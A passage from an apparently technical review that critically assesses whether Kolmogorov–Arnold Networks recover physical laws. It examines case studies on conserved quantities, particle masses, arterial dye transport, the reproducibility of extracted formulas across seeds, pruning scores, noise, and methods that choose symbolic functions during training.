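2(E + e^p − λ cosh p) = (λ − cosh p)² + (2E − λ² + 2e^p − cosh² p).

The function of p in the second bracket, 2e^p − cosh² p, combines two functions, so no single library entry matches it. Alice used a squared cosh there. She could have found the combination only by knowing the answer or by breaking down that curve separately.

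Liu and colleagues present these choices as a strength because the user can trade accuracy for simplicity. Alice's example shows that a person can work with a KAN. But the researchers knew the correct boundary when they wrote her story. A real student would have to choose between a cosh formula with about 97% accuracy and a parabola with 95.4%, without knowing that neither was exact.

### Conserved quantities and equations of motion

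*KAN 2.0* moves from classifying data to finding the quantities that physicists use to describe motion. One example is a conserved quantity, such as energy, which stays constant as a system moves. If a state z changes at the rate f(z), then a function H is conserved exactly when

f(z) · ∇H(z) = 0

for every state. A KAN can represent H, and training can push this expression towards zero at randomly chosen states. A function that is constant everywhere would also satisfy the equation, so the training rule divides the gradient by its length to rule out this useless answer.

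The test system was a weight on springs that moves in two dimensions, with position (x, y) and momentum (p_x, p_y). The researchers gave the KAN four inputs, two multiplication nodes and one output. Training with three different seeds produced a different known conserved quantity each time: the energy of motion along x, the energy along y, and the angular momentum xp_y − yp_x. The researchers supplied the equations of motion, so the KAN did not have to learn them from observations. Any combination of conserved quantities is also conserved, so a network could equally well have returned the sum of the two energies.

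In another experiment, the KAN learned a Lagrangian, a function of position and velocity from which one can derive a system's motion. In simple mechanics, the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The researchers trained the KAN to predict accelerations, and to keep training stable they started it with the usual kinetic energy, half the square of the velocity. For a pendulum, the velocity curve remained a parabola and the position curve became a cosine. The software listed both functions at the top of its suggestions, but the network had to find only the cosine because the researchers had supplied the parabola.

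The automatic search did less well for an object moving near the speed of light in a uniform field. It found that the potential energy is proportional to position but failed to identify the formula for the velocity curve, which *KAN 2.0* gives as (1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1, with v measured as a fraction of the speed of light. After the researchers set the formula's first step to a square, the search included the power −1/2 in its top five suggestions for the second step, but the power 1/2 fitted slightly better. They chose −1/2 because kinetic energy must become infinite as an object approaches the speed of light.

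Their reasoning is correct for kinetic energy, but in relativity the velocity term of the Lagrangian is not the kinetic energy. Textbooks give this term as −√(1 − v²), apart from an optional constant, which stays finite. If the accelerations came from real relativistic motion, the better-fitting power of 1/2 was right, and prior knowledge led the researchers away from it. If they generated the accelerations from their own expression, the power of −1/2 correctly describes the simulation but not a real object.

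Prior knowledge had mixed effects in a third experiment too, on a simulated rubber-like material. The task was to recover the law that connects the forces inside the material, P, with its deformation, F. For one component, the researchers started with the law for small deformations and then guessed that the determinant of F, which measures the change in volume, should be an extra input. With this help the KAN returned

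P₁₁ = 0.42(F₁₁² + F₁₂² + F₁₃² − 1) + 0.28 log(det F),

which is the true formula with its constants rounded. For the component P₁₂, starting with the law for small deformations left the network stuck near that law, with a loss of 7 × 10⁻³. Starting from random curves instead gave the correct formula and a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹. *KAN 2.0* cautions that the lesson is not that a KAN can rediscover exact formulas, because the researchers' knowledge had influenced the process.

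An ordinary MLP at first outperformed a KAN at finding the change of time coordinate that reveals a hidden symmetry in the space around a black hole. The MLP learned the known smooth curve with a loss of 10⁻⁸. The KAN's loss plateaued at 10⁻³ because its curve switched at one radius from the correct solution to that solution's mirror image. The researchers then trained the KAN to copy the MLP's curve and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, which reduced its loss to 10⁻¹⁵, well below the MLP's.

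### Formulas for thermoelectric materials

The systems so far had few inputs and known laws. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with many inputs and no known law. It predicts two properties of thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. These are the Seebeck coefficient, the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference, and the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can conduct.

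The dataset held 15,000 materials, with band gaps and Seebeck coefficients computed by quantum-mechanical simulation. Another neural network, Crystalformer, converted each crystal structure into 128 numbers, which were the inputs to a [128,16,1] KAN. On test materials, the KAN reached an R² of 0.968 for the band gap and 0.851 for the Seebeck coefficient.

Fronzi and colleagues give two thresholds for removing edges, 0.01 for the size of the coefficients and 0.02 for the attribution score. They report that pruning changed R² by no more than 0.02. They then matched the remaining curves to functions from a library of more than 25, with a minimum R² of 0.9 for a match. This is far below the 0.99 or more that the correct functions reached in the worked example, yet 21 of the 96 matches in their tables have an R² below 0.9.

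For each property they kept the two inputs with the highest attribution scores and two of the 16 hidden nodes. The formulas look short:

- band gap = cos S + sin S, where S depends on inputs 39 and 68
- Seebeck coefficient = tanh S + |S|, where S depends on inputs 39 and 83

But S is a weighted sum of 32 named functions, 16 for each input. In a [128,16,1] KAN, each hidden node receives only one curve from each input, whereas S adds up the curves that lead to all 16 nodes. The weights are either equal or proportional to the R² of each match. S is therefore a new function built from pieces of the network, and the pruned network's accuracy is not evidence of the formula's accuracy. The cosine in the band-gap formula is one of the poorest matches in the tables, with an R² of 0.59.

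The inputs are a deeper difficulty. Input 39 is one of 128 values that Crystalformer learned, and unlike a temperature, mass or distance, it has no known physical meaning. Even if a formula in these inputs were exact, a physicist would still have to interpret them.

Fronzi and colleagues say that their plots qualitatively show the expected physical behaviour, but warn that the formulas may not correspond to unique physical mechanisms. In the version published under the same title, Fronzi, Ford and colleagues (2026) add that they imposed no physical form and selected the expressions "purely on the basis of data fitting". The Seebeck coefficient tends to rise with the band gap. The MLP's predictions showed this trend weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.11, but the KAN's did not, with a correlation of −0.02. The researchers suggest that the KAN's smooth splines may have removed a real pattern.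 The study shows that a KAN can predict these properties, but it does not provide a law of thermoelectric materials.

### A held-out particle

A better test of a formula is whether it predicts data left out of training. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* includes such a test for a family of ten particles with four distinct masses. Physicists describe each particle by its isospin I and hypercharge Y. The known law for this family is that the mass rises by nearly the same amount each time Y falls by one.

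The researchers trained a KAN on three of the masses, with random variations to represent measurement error, and left out the heaviest particle, the Ω⁻. The KAN gave

M = 1383.39 − 147.62Y,

which predicts 1,679 MeV for the Ω⁻. The measured mass is 1,672 MeV. This is a successful prediction on data that the network had not used, but it was not a demanding one. An ordinary straight line through the other three masses predicts about 1,684 MeV.

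They also looked for the general Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, in which the coefficient of Y² must be −1/4 of that of I(I + 1). After some algebra, the KAN's formula for the same family was

M = 1344.47 − 181.22Y + 20.66 I(I + 1) − 8.67Y²,

where the ratio is −0.42. The final version in the paper is

M = 689.73 − 672.27Y + 348.03 I(I + 1) − 90.51Y²,

where the ratio is −0.26, much closer to the law. The two formulas make identical predictions. In this family Y = 2I − 2, so the expression I(I + 1) − Y²/4 − 3Y/2 − 2 is zero for every particle, and the second formula is the first plus 327.37 times this zero. A larger multiple would bring the ratio as close to −1/4 as anyone liked. The apparent agreement with the law came from the algebra after training, not from the masses or the network.

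### A new model of flow in arteries

The strongest candidate for a discovery is a model of how a contrast agent, the dye that makes blood vessels visible in medical images, spreads along an artery. In *Discovery of an explicit closure dispersion model for contrast-agent transport in arteries*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for a new formula.

Blood flows faster in the middle of an artery than near the wall, so it stretches a patch of dye along the vessel. A full simulation has to follow the dye across the width of the vessel as well as along it. The classical shortcut, Taylor–Aris theory, tracks only the average concentration at each point along the vessel. It accounts for the stretching by replacing the dye's diffusivity D with a larger effective value, which for steady flow is

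D_eff = D(1 + Pe²/48).

The radial Péclet number, Pe = UR/D, compares the product of the flow speed U and the vessel radius R with the diffusivity D. The theory assumes that diffusion quickly evens out the dye across the vessel, but this assumption fails in arteries, where Pe is at least 100,000. In an example from Wang, Gong and colleagues, blood takes two seconds to travel through a 40-centimetre tube. With Pe = 100,000, the classical formula would spread the dye over nearly two metres in that time, so the theory predicts that dye entering the tube appears at the far end almost at once.

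The researchers kept the form of the classical equation but added two unknown correction factors, one for how fast the flow carries the dye and one for how fast the dye spreads. They required both factors to approach 1 at low Péclet numbers, where the classical equation works. They then ran full simulations, compared the dye entering the tube with the dye leaving it, and used a modified KAN to find how the factors depend on the flow speed, the vessel radius and the diffusivity.

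In the resulting model, the effective diffusivity at high Pe grows in proportion to Pe rather than to its square, and the flow carries the average concentration more slowly than the classical equation assumes. The physical explanation is that the spreading term now includes part of the transport that the classical equation assigned to the flow. Wang, Gong and colleagues report that the model agrees closely with the full simulations, where the classical theory is far off, and that it gives better estimates of blood speed from the movement of the dye.

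The researchers supplied much of this result by choosing the equation, leaving out its higher-order terms and deciding which quantities the corrections could depend on. The KAN had to find two functions within that framework. This is a smaller task than finding a law from raw data, but nobody had an explicit formula for this regime to guide it. The model also predicts linear instead of quadratic growth, which others can test.

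The model is still only partly confirmed, because the simulations used to test it solve the same equations as those used to build it. They can show that the model reproduces the full calculation, but not that the calculation describes a living artery. Measurements of dye in real vessels, or in a laboratory tube at similar Péclet numbers, would provide independent evidence, as a proof did for DeepMind's knot formula.

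## Whether repeated runs give the same formula

Most of these case studies report one formula for each problem, usually the best one the researchers obtained. But training a KAN involves random choices, and the user also chooses the penalty strength, the grid size and the function library. If a small change in any of these produces a different formula, there is little reason to treat the first one as a law.

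One tests this by repeating the whole procedure with one thing changed and comparing the results. The comparison has to include the formulas, because they can change while the predictions stay the same. For example, the nested knot formula that Liu and colleagues extracted and their short ratio of polynomials each had an r² of 0.997 with the mathematicians' slope. Their predictions are nearly interchangeable, but a mathematician would get very different ideas about knots from the two formulas.

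### What changes with the seed

In Liu and colleagues' worked example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), training without the entropy penalty produced duplicate functions. Even with the penalty, an "unlucky seed" could leave the pruned network too large. Changing the order of the spline's polynomials also altered the graph, and these changes followed no clearer pattern than those from changing the seed. Liu and colleagues show plots of individual networks but don't count the unlucky seeds, so the failure rate is unknown even for this easy example.

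In another experiment, they trained a network to find any relation among six variables, using the method of real and shuffled data that they later applied to knots. The data contained two relations, x₃ = exp(sin(x₁) + x₂²) and x₅ = x₄³, and x₆ was unrelated to the rest. The network found the first relation with seed 0 and the second with seed 2024. Both answers are correct, so running many seeds is a sensible way to collect relations. Similarly, *KAN 2.0* found three conserved quantities with three seeds. However, a researcher who ran the network only once would have no sign that another relation existed.

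The disagreement between runs on relativistic mass in *KAN 2.0* is more serious. With seed 0, the trained network had two active edges, from the rest mass m₀ and the factor γ, and a loss of about 10⁻⁶. With seed 1, it also kept an edge from β = v/c, and its loss was about 100 times higher. A reader of the second network would wrongly conclude that the mass depends on β separately from γ.

*KAN 2.0* suggests that such variation can be seen as a feature or a bug. A weaker solution may still offer an insight, and the user can rule it out by testing the rival hypotheses. Here the errors made the choice easy, but with measurement noise of even 1%, losses of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ would be practically indistinguishable, and the user would have to fall back on choosing the smaller graph.

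### Curves that agree only where there are data

Running more seeds does not resolve every ambiguity. Between −1 and 1, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by at most about 0.008, but at x = 3 the sine is 0.14 and the polynomial is −1.5. A network trained on inputs between −1 and 1 can match either function closely, because the data include no inputs where the two differ substantially.

The usual software would not return this polynomial for a single edge, because it only stretches and shifts named functions, and x³ treated this way has no separate linear term. But it could make the same kind of mistake by choosing tanh. The curve √2·tanh(x/√2) stays within 0.02 of sin x on this range, which gives an R² above 0.999, but beyond it the curve rises to 1.37 at x = 3. In the worked example, even the correct sine scored only 0.9994 because the spline was slightly inaccurate.

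The worked example avoided this problem because its data covered a full period of sin(πx). If x had ranged only from −0.3 to 0.3, tanh would have fit almost as well.

A wrong choice on one edge also affects the rest of the network. Suppose the true function is exp(sin x + y²) and the software puts the tanh curve on the edge from x. When x = y = 1, the hidden node's value is 0.02 too high, and the exponential turns this into an error of about 0.12 in the output. Retraining the constants can reduce the error, but only by moving the constants on the other edges away from their correct values. Standard matching does not account for this effect because it treats each curve separately.

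### Choosing functions inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues address this problem in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. Starting from a trained and pruned network, their main method works as follows:

1. Select the most important edge that still has a spline.
2. Save the network, put a candidate function on that edge, and retrain the whole network for 100 steps.
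3. Record the whole network's error on validation data, restore the saved network, and repeat with the next candidate.
4. When all 25 candidates have had a turn, keep the one with the lowest error and move on to the next edge.

Each new choice therefore depends on the functions already in place. The method is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier choice, so an early mistake can persist. It also needs 25 × 100 = 2,500 training steps for each edge, whereas an ordinary training stage in the same study takes 200.

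The researchers compared this greedy method with standard matching, both on ordinary spline KANs and on FastKAN, a version that builds its curves from Gaussian bumps. They also tested a fifth method, which used learned gates to choose the functions during training.

They tested all five on ten Feynman equations, with up to 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points for each. They ran one experiment with three seeds and fixed settings, and another in which they varied one setting at a time: the number of addition nodes (5 to 100), the penalty strength λ (0.0001 to 0.1), or the number of pruning rounds (one, three or five). The table gives mean squared errors on six of the equations for the two methods that start from splines.

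| Equation | Standard, three seeds (mean ± standard deviation) | Greedy, three seeds (mean ± standard deviation) | Standard, median over settings | Greedy, median over settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 107 ± 143 | 0.072 ± 0.023 | 9.49 | 0.033 |
| Kinetic energy | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.74 ± 0.39 | 69.4 | 0.64 |
| Gravitation | 0.14 ± 0.22 | 0.00029 ± 0.00015 | 0.099 | 0.00025 |
| Relativistic mass | 0.061 ± 0.014 | 0.0026 ± 0.0025 | 0.074 | 0.0024 |
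| Doppler shift | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.020 ± 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.0027 |
| Magnetic moment | 0.00072 ± 0.00012 | 0.00064 ± 0.00035 | 0.00022 | 0.00067 |

The standard method could go badly wrong on a single run. For kinetic energy, the standard deviation of its error over three runs is nearly the largest that three positive numbers with that mean can have, so one run must have had an error of about 3,900, while the other two averaged roughly 35.

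The greedy method had a lower mean error over the three seeds than the standard method on all ten equations, and a smaller standard deviation on eight. Relative to the mean error, however, its standard deviation was smaller on only six. The greedy method clearly reduces the typical error and prevents some very large ones, but the evidence that it makes runs agree with one another is weaker.

It was not always the best choice either. On the magnetic moment equation, standard matching had a median error about a third as large when the settings varied. FastKAN with standard matching did better still, and also had the lowest median error on two other equations. The way the network represents its curves evidently affects how easily the software can match them to symbolic functions. The method with learned gates had no successful runs on two equations, possibly because pruning removed good candidates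 before the gates had settled.

Three seeds are also few, since a method that fails half the time will still succeed on all three in one case out of eight. The seed determined both the starting network and the split between training and test data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

A bigger limitation is that Sovrano and colleagues measured prediction error but not how well the formulas agreed. They judged by inspection that the greedy method gave more consistent formulas. For future work, they propose direct measures of agreement, such as the overlap between the functions in two formulas or the number of edits needed to turn one formula into the other.

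The errors show that typical runs did not recover the exact formula. The lowest median error for any method on any equation was about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.006, well above rounding error. Either the formulas had the wrong form, or they had the right form and the short final training had not yet reached the exact constants.

### Pruning scores that depend on the data

Results can diverge during pruning, before anyone assigns a symbolic function to a curve, because a change in the data can reorder the edge norms. The curve eˣ averages 0.63 on inputs from −1 to 0 and 1.72 on inputs from 0 to 1, while x² averages 1/3 on both. An edge carrying eˣ thus seems about twice as important as one carrying x² on the first range and about five times as important on the second.

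Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* that the standard software makes this worse because it overwrites its stored node values every time it processes data. Running the network on a new batch before pruning can therefore change which nodes survive.

Their alternative scores each node by its Shapley value. For a group S of nodes in a layer, let v(S) be the network's average output when only those nodes pass on their values. In a layer of n nodes, the score of node i is

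Shap(i) = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all groups that leave out node i, |S| is the size of the group, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The score is the average change in output when node i joins, with every group size counting equally. A layer of five nodes has only 32 groups, so the calculation can be exact. For layers of eight or more nodes, the researchers estimate the scores by adding the nodes in many random orders.

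In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the output is a sum with one term for each hidden node. A node adds the same amount whichever other nodes are present, so its Shapley value is the average output of its outgoing edge. If that output is never negative, the score equals the edge norm, which depends on the input range as described above. Adding 5 to one outgoing curve and subtracting 5 from another changes both scores but no predictions. A curve that swings equally far above and below zero can score zero even if the formula depends on it. The definition therefore does not guarantee stable scores, despite the term "shift-invariant" in the paper's title.

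In the researchers' tests, the Shapley scores were nonetheless more stable than the standard ones. The researchers trained networks with five hidden nodes on four of Liu and colleagues' toy functions, using inputs between −1 and 1, and computed both sets of scores on the full range and on each half. For x₁x₂, the standard method ranked the second node highest on the full range but the first node highest on both halves, while the Shapley method ranked the second node highest all three times. The Shapley scores still varied somewhat. For the function with the tanh, the top node's share was 62% on the full range and 45% on the negative half.

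These results are averages over 50 runs, but the runs probably all started from the same initial network. The same numbered node usually ranked highest, which would be unlikely with different initial networks because node numbers are arbitrary.

Fan and colleagues then removed the same number of nodes with each method and retrained the networks. The table gives the RMSE on test data, with standard deviations.

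| Function | Standard scores | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0.00055 ± 0.00008 | 0.00031 ± 0.00005 |
| exp(J₀(20x₁) + x₂²) | 0.558 ± 0.030 | 0.536 ± 0.013 |
| tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)) | 0.129 ± 0.041 | 0.109 ± 0.013 |
| exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²) | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 0.612 ± 0.012 |

Only the improvement on x₁x₂ is large compared with the spread. The last row is odd, because one hidden node can represent this function exactly. Kucherenko and Shah's pruned network had an error of 0.0028 on it, more than 200 times lower. Retraining evidently failed under both scores. For three of the four functions, the researchers had also trained without a sparsity penalty, so nothing particularly pushed the unneeded nodes to become idle before pruning.

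Formula recovery was also tested with importance scores calculated on half of the input range. The Shapley scores had their clearest success with x₁x₂, where they led to x₁x₂ plus a small constant, while the standard scores led to a formula containing −0.01x₂ and 0.01 exp(x₁). For the tanh function, the Shapley scores led to the right types of function, but the coefficients of the fourth-power terms were 1.6, 2 and 5, when all three should be 5. The standard scores led to an unrelated expression with a sine and a square.

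On the other two functions, both methods kept the same node and so gave the same formula. Fan and colleagues count the formula with the Bessel function as correct, but it contains J₀(9.91x₁) where the true function has J₀(20x₁). This may be because the software's default search range for the inner scale factor ends at 10. If so, repeated runs with the default setting could give the same wrong formula.

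Each of these formulas came from a single trained network. The researchers explain that a person has to guide the extraction, which makes many randomised repetitions impractical. This applies to any version of the procedure in which a user chooses functions by hand from plots. A fair test of repeatability would have to automate those choices or ask several people to make them independently.

### Noise in the measurements

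All the data in these experiments came from exact formulas. Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Functions with Noise*, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 3,000 training values and compared the results with those from clean data.

| Function | Test RMSE, clean data | Test RMSE, noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| exp(sin(πx) + y²) | 0.0055 | 0.032 |
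| xy | 0.0013 | 0.032 |
| exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))) | 0.0042 | 0.034 |

The error grew by a factor of 6 to 24. The researchers conclude that KANs are vulnerable to noise because their smooth edge functions cannot represent a function made rough by noise. But a network that reproduced the noise would be further from the true function, so smoothness ought to help.

The errors are also about the size expected from ordinary statistics. When a model with p adjustable parameters is fitted to N data points by least squares, noise of size σ typically causes an error of about σ√(p/N). For the 120 spline weights of a [2,5,1] KAN, this gives 0.2 × √(120/3,000) = 0.04. The measured errors were slightly lower. Shen and colleagues did not train any MLPs for comparison, so their results do not show that KANs handle noise worse than other networks.

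By the same rule, 25 times as much data should cut the error to a fifth. In a further test with different noise levels, Shen and colleagues found that the error fell by factors of 6.3, 4.3 and 4.7 on the three functions. Smoothing the data before training helped only when the noise was about as strong as the signal or stronger. Collecting more data is therefore the more reliable remedy, but halving the error takes four times as many measurements.

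Noise also made it harder to choose a network shape. A [4,2,1,1] KAN can represent the four-variable function exactly, but with noisy data its error fluctuated and sometimes rose when the researchers supplied more data or reduced the noise. A larger [4,4,2,1] network improved steadily. A user comparing the two by their errors would have chosen the larger one, whose graph is more complicated than the formula needs.

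*KAN versus MLP on Irregular or Noisy Functions* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, compared KANs and MLPs with nearly equal numbers of parameters on functions of one variable. For smooth functions such as x² with noise added, the paper contradicts itself, first reporting a lower test error for KANs when the noise is low and then a better fit for MLPs when the noise is minor. In functions with sudden jumps, noise hid the jumps, and both kinds of network had trouble finding them even with more data. On extreme functions such as 1/x and cos(1/x), KANs fitted much better than MLPs, and noise made little difference to either network.

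Both noise studies measured predictions and did not extract formulas. Noise could affect formulas more than predictions, because candidate functions often have very close scores. In the worked example, the hyperbolic cosine's R² was only 0.0015 higher than that of the correct parabola. For y² on inputs between −1 and 1, that gap corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01 in the curve. In Shen and colleagues' test of the same function, noise caused an error of 0.03 in the network's output. Part of that error comes from other edges, but even a third of it on the edge from y could change which function ranks first.

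## Methods that choose the formula during training

The standard procedure trains free-form curves and matches them to functions in a library afterwards, so nothing during training favours curves that have a match. If several sets of curves fit the data equally well, the network may learn one that matches nothing in the library. Newer methods use the library during training, or use training to determine which edges and layers to keep.

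*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* shows the problem with the function sin(x)/x, for x between 1 and 15. The network had one multiplication node, with two edges leading to it from x. A reader would hope to find sin x on one edge and 1/x on the other. An ordinary KAN fitted the function accurately, but neither of its curves was close to a named function. The paper calls this a "pathological decomposition". It can arise because, for any function g that is never zero,

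sin(x)/x = [g(x) sin x] · [1/(x g(x))].

Every choice of g gives the same predictions, so the prediction error gives training no reason to prefer g = 1.

### Gates and description length

The paper's remedy uses gates. A gate is a number z that multiplies one part of a network, so z = 1 keeps the part and z = 0 removes it completely. An L0 penalty counts the open gates, so it is the same for a large curve as for a small one. The L1 penalty shrinks edges but, with the usual training methods, rarely brings them to exactly zero, so edges below a threshold have to be pruned afterwards.

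The difficulty is that a count jumps from one whole number to the next, and backpropagation needs a smooth slope. Christos Louizos and colleagues solved this in 2018 by making the gates random during training. For each gate, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ( [log u − log(1 − u) + α] / τ ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), τ is fixed at 2/3, and α is a learnable number that sets the odds. It then stretches s to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off everything below 0 or above 1. With α = 0, the gate is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and somewhere between in the rest. The probability that the gate is not zero is σ(α + 1.6). This changes smoothly with α, so training can penalise it. After training, the software keeps the parts whose probability is above one half.

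The penalty also needs a price for each open gate. The principle of minimum description length favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and of the errors it leaves. The softly symbolified KAN, or S2KAN, approximates that length by

½ log(MSE) + β k log(n)/(2n),

where MSE is the mean squared error, n is the number of data points, k is the expected number of parameters behind open gates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With n = 800 and β = 1, each parameter adds about 0.0042. Removing a named function with one coefficient therefore pays if the squared error rises by less than about 0.8%. A spline with ten grid intervals counts as 15 parameters, so removing it pays if the squared error rises by less than about 13%. The objective thus prefers named functions wherever they fit nearly as well as a free curve.

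### Mixing named functions with a free curve

Each edge of an S2KAN holds a sum of gated terms:

φ(x) = Σ_m z_m c_m ψ_m(x) + z_s·spline(x).

The functions ψ_m come from a dictionary, and each has its own gate z_m and coefficient c_m. Another gate, z_s, controls the spline together with its SiLU term. Training applies the penalty only after a warm-up period. The initialization favors the dictionary functions, whose gates start out nonzero with a probability of about 83%, compared with 65% for the spline gate.

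On sin(x)/x, the new network put a sine on one edge and a reciprocal on the other. The test was easy because the dictionary contained little besides x, 1/x and a few sines and cosines. The published plot shows a single seed.

For larger tests, the researchers defined symbolic fidelity as the percentage of active edges whose curves can be matched by a short sum of named functions. At the strictest setting, an edge counts only if a single x, x² or sine function, stretched and shifted, fits its curve with an R² of at least 0.9999. The score applies to each edge separately, and the researchers concede that a network with a perfect score can still produce a cumbersome formula.

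In predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, an ordinary [13,32,1] KAN used 6,720 parameters and reached a median R² of 0.915, while the S2KAN kept about 76 parameters and reached 0.894. In the S2KAN, 78% of the active edges could each be described by one named function, but in a typical run of the ordinary KAN, none could. On three other datasets, S2KANs were four to ten times smaller than ordinary KANs, and R² differed by at most 0.014.

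These size comparisons overstate the new method's advantage, because the researchers did not apply the standard sparsity penalty or pruning to the ordinary KANs. The smaller concrete network still had 61 active edges, far too many to read as a law.

The S2KAN's predictions made more physical sense than the ordinary KAN's. Concrete normally gains strength as it cures, but the ordinary KAN predicted a drop of more than one megapascal at some age for 64% of recipes, compared with 9% for the S2KAN. In one network the researchers traced, the four most important branches depended on age only through log(age + 1), an input they had supplied because engineers already knew that strength grows roughly with the logarithm of age. The main branch combined a straight line with sine and cosine terms. Together, these terms rise at a steadily slowing rate over the observed ages, but they may not keep rising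 at later ages.

### What compression can cost

A strong penalty can remove behaviour that matters. The researchers also modelled a simulated food chain of three species whose populations fluctuate chaotically, so small differences in the starting populations grow over time. With β = 1, the S2KAN used about 88 parameters, compared with 405 for the ordinary KAN, but its error in predicting the next step was five times larger. The typical compressed model also failed to reproduce the chaos. Its leading Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow, was about zero, while the true value is 0.008.

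On another chaotic system, the Ikeda map from optics, the S2KAN used 60% fewer parameters than the ordinary KAN and had less than a quarter of its error. With one of the ten random seeds, though, the S2KAN settled into the wrong long-run behaviour. For both systems, the researchers had added fractions similar to those in the true equations to the dictionary.

The penalty does not reliably find the shortest formula either. One failure on the standard test formulas is especially revealing. The target was sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, the network had the shape [1,3,1], and the dictionary included 1, x, x² and sin x. By a standard identity,

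sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 = ½ sin(x² + x) + ½ sin(x² − x) − 1.

Two hidden nodes can hold x² + x and x² − x, so the network could have represented the target exactly with seven dictionary terms, but training did not find this formula. The typical run kept about 58 parameters and reached an R² of only 0.95, while the ordinary KAN's R² rounded to 1.0000.

Even x³ + x² + x on a single edge ended with about 20 parameters, more than the 15 of a plain spline, although three dictionary terms would have been enough. This is probably because the objective uses the logarithm of the error. On data without noise, a superfluous term can improve the objective overall by reducing an already tiny error by a few per cent.

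Named functions also cause numerical problems that splines avoid. A reciprocal grows without bound near zero, a logarithm is undefined for negative inputs, and an edge's inputs change throughout training. The software therefore substitutes protected versions, such as √max(x, 10⁻⁸) for the square root. Training took about 1.6 times as long as for an ordinary KAN.

### When no named function fits

Every edge keeps a spline as a fallback. On the concrete and power-plant data, every S2KAN closed all its splines. On the aircraft-wing noise and superconductor data, every network kept at least one, which suggests that the dictionary was not sufficient for those data.

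A surviving spline can reveal a function missing from the dictionary. When the researchers removed 1/x from the dictionary and repeated the sin(x)/x experiment, the spline learned 1/x almost exactly with three of five seeds, which the ordinary KAN's splines never did. Having a sine available for one edge evidently helped determine the shape of the other. A user would still have to recognise the curve or test it against functions outside the dictionary.

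A function missing from the dictionary may also go unnoticed, because the network can approximate it with others. The dictionary for the standard formulas contained no logarithm or square root, but two of the targets were log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) and √x. With a hidden layer, the S2KANs matched both with an R² above 0.99 by combining the functions they had. At least 78% of their active edges then passed the fidelity test with two named functions per edge, compared with at most 17% for ordinary KANs. A user would see familiar functions throughout the network, but not the logarithm or square root in the target. Symbolic fidelity measures whether someone can write the network down using named functions, so it can be high even when the network has not recovered the target formula.

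### Forcing a single choice

*Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) has no fallback, so every unit in the finished network applies exactly one named function. Unlike in a standard KAN, each unit applies its function to a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, s = w·h + b.

At the start of training, a unit has several such sums to choose from (three in most of the tests), and each sum passes through a mixture of all the functions in the library:

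Σ_p α_p [ A_p f_p(γ_p s + β_p) + B_p ].

The mixing weights α_p are positive and add up to 1. The other four constants stretch and shift each function, as a, b, c and d do in symbolic fitting. Training becomes discrete in stages:

1. Each function has a learnable score, and a softmax turns the scores into mixing weights. Dividing the scores by a high "temperature" keeps the weights spread out, and random noise makes training try different functions.
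2. The temperature gradually falls. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and ignoring the noise, the weights are 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 1, but 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing at 0.1. An entropy penalty pushes in the same direction, and another penalty discourages the sums within a unit from choosing the same function.
3. The software then "hardens" the network. It keeps the highest-scoring function for each sum and one sum for each unit, and it can also delete idle units.
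4. With the structure fixed, training continues on the constants alone.

Unlike the entropy in Liu and colleagues' penalty, the entropy here measures how undecided the choice of function is.

A network with two layers of two units fitted x² with a relative error of about 0.001%. It kept a linear function followed by a square from a library that also included sines, exponentials and other functions. The fit remained accurate outside the training range.

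The second test function was sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x). The network chose sines, a cosine, a square and the function 1/(1 + x²), which Faroughi and colleagues regard as reflecting the key components of the target. But the network combines these functions incorrectly. Its final layer adds a cosine to a 1/(1 + x²) curve, each applied to a combination of sines, whereas the true formula multiplies a sine by 1/(1 + x²). The relative error of 0.8% is also far too large for exact recovery from clean data. A correct list of functions can still be useful, and Faroughi and colleagues suggest using it in SINDy, a program that builds equations from a list of candidate terms.

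Their tests on differential equations have a similar weakness. In one, the network had to satisfy an equation whose solution is sin³(6x), using 100 measurements, and also estimate an unknown constant in the equation. For x between −4 and 4, the solution's relative error was 0.9%, compared with about 21% for both a KAN built from Chebyshev polynomials and an MLP. The estimated constant was 0.6985, and the true value is 0.7. This is a strong numerical result. But the finished network had four layers of six units, nearly all sines and cosines, although

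sin³(6x) = ¾ sin(6x) − ¼ sin(18x).

Two sine units in a single layer would therefore have given the exact solution. The researchers had switched off the deletion of idle units for this test, so the network could not shrink to that size. They take the many sines as evidence that the method finds the correct functional form, but a reader would be unlikely to recognize sin³(6x) in 24 nested functions.

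The choices also changed with the data. The researchers trained one network on 20 seconds of an oscillator's motion and another on 50 seconds. They supplied the form of the equation, and the networks recovered its constants well, apart from a 7% error in the damping over the longer period. The two networks used mostly the same few functions, but in different layers and combinations, so making the choice during training does not by itself make runs agree.

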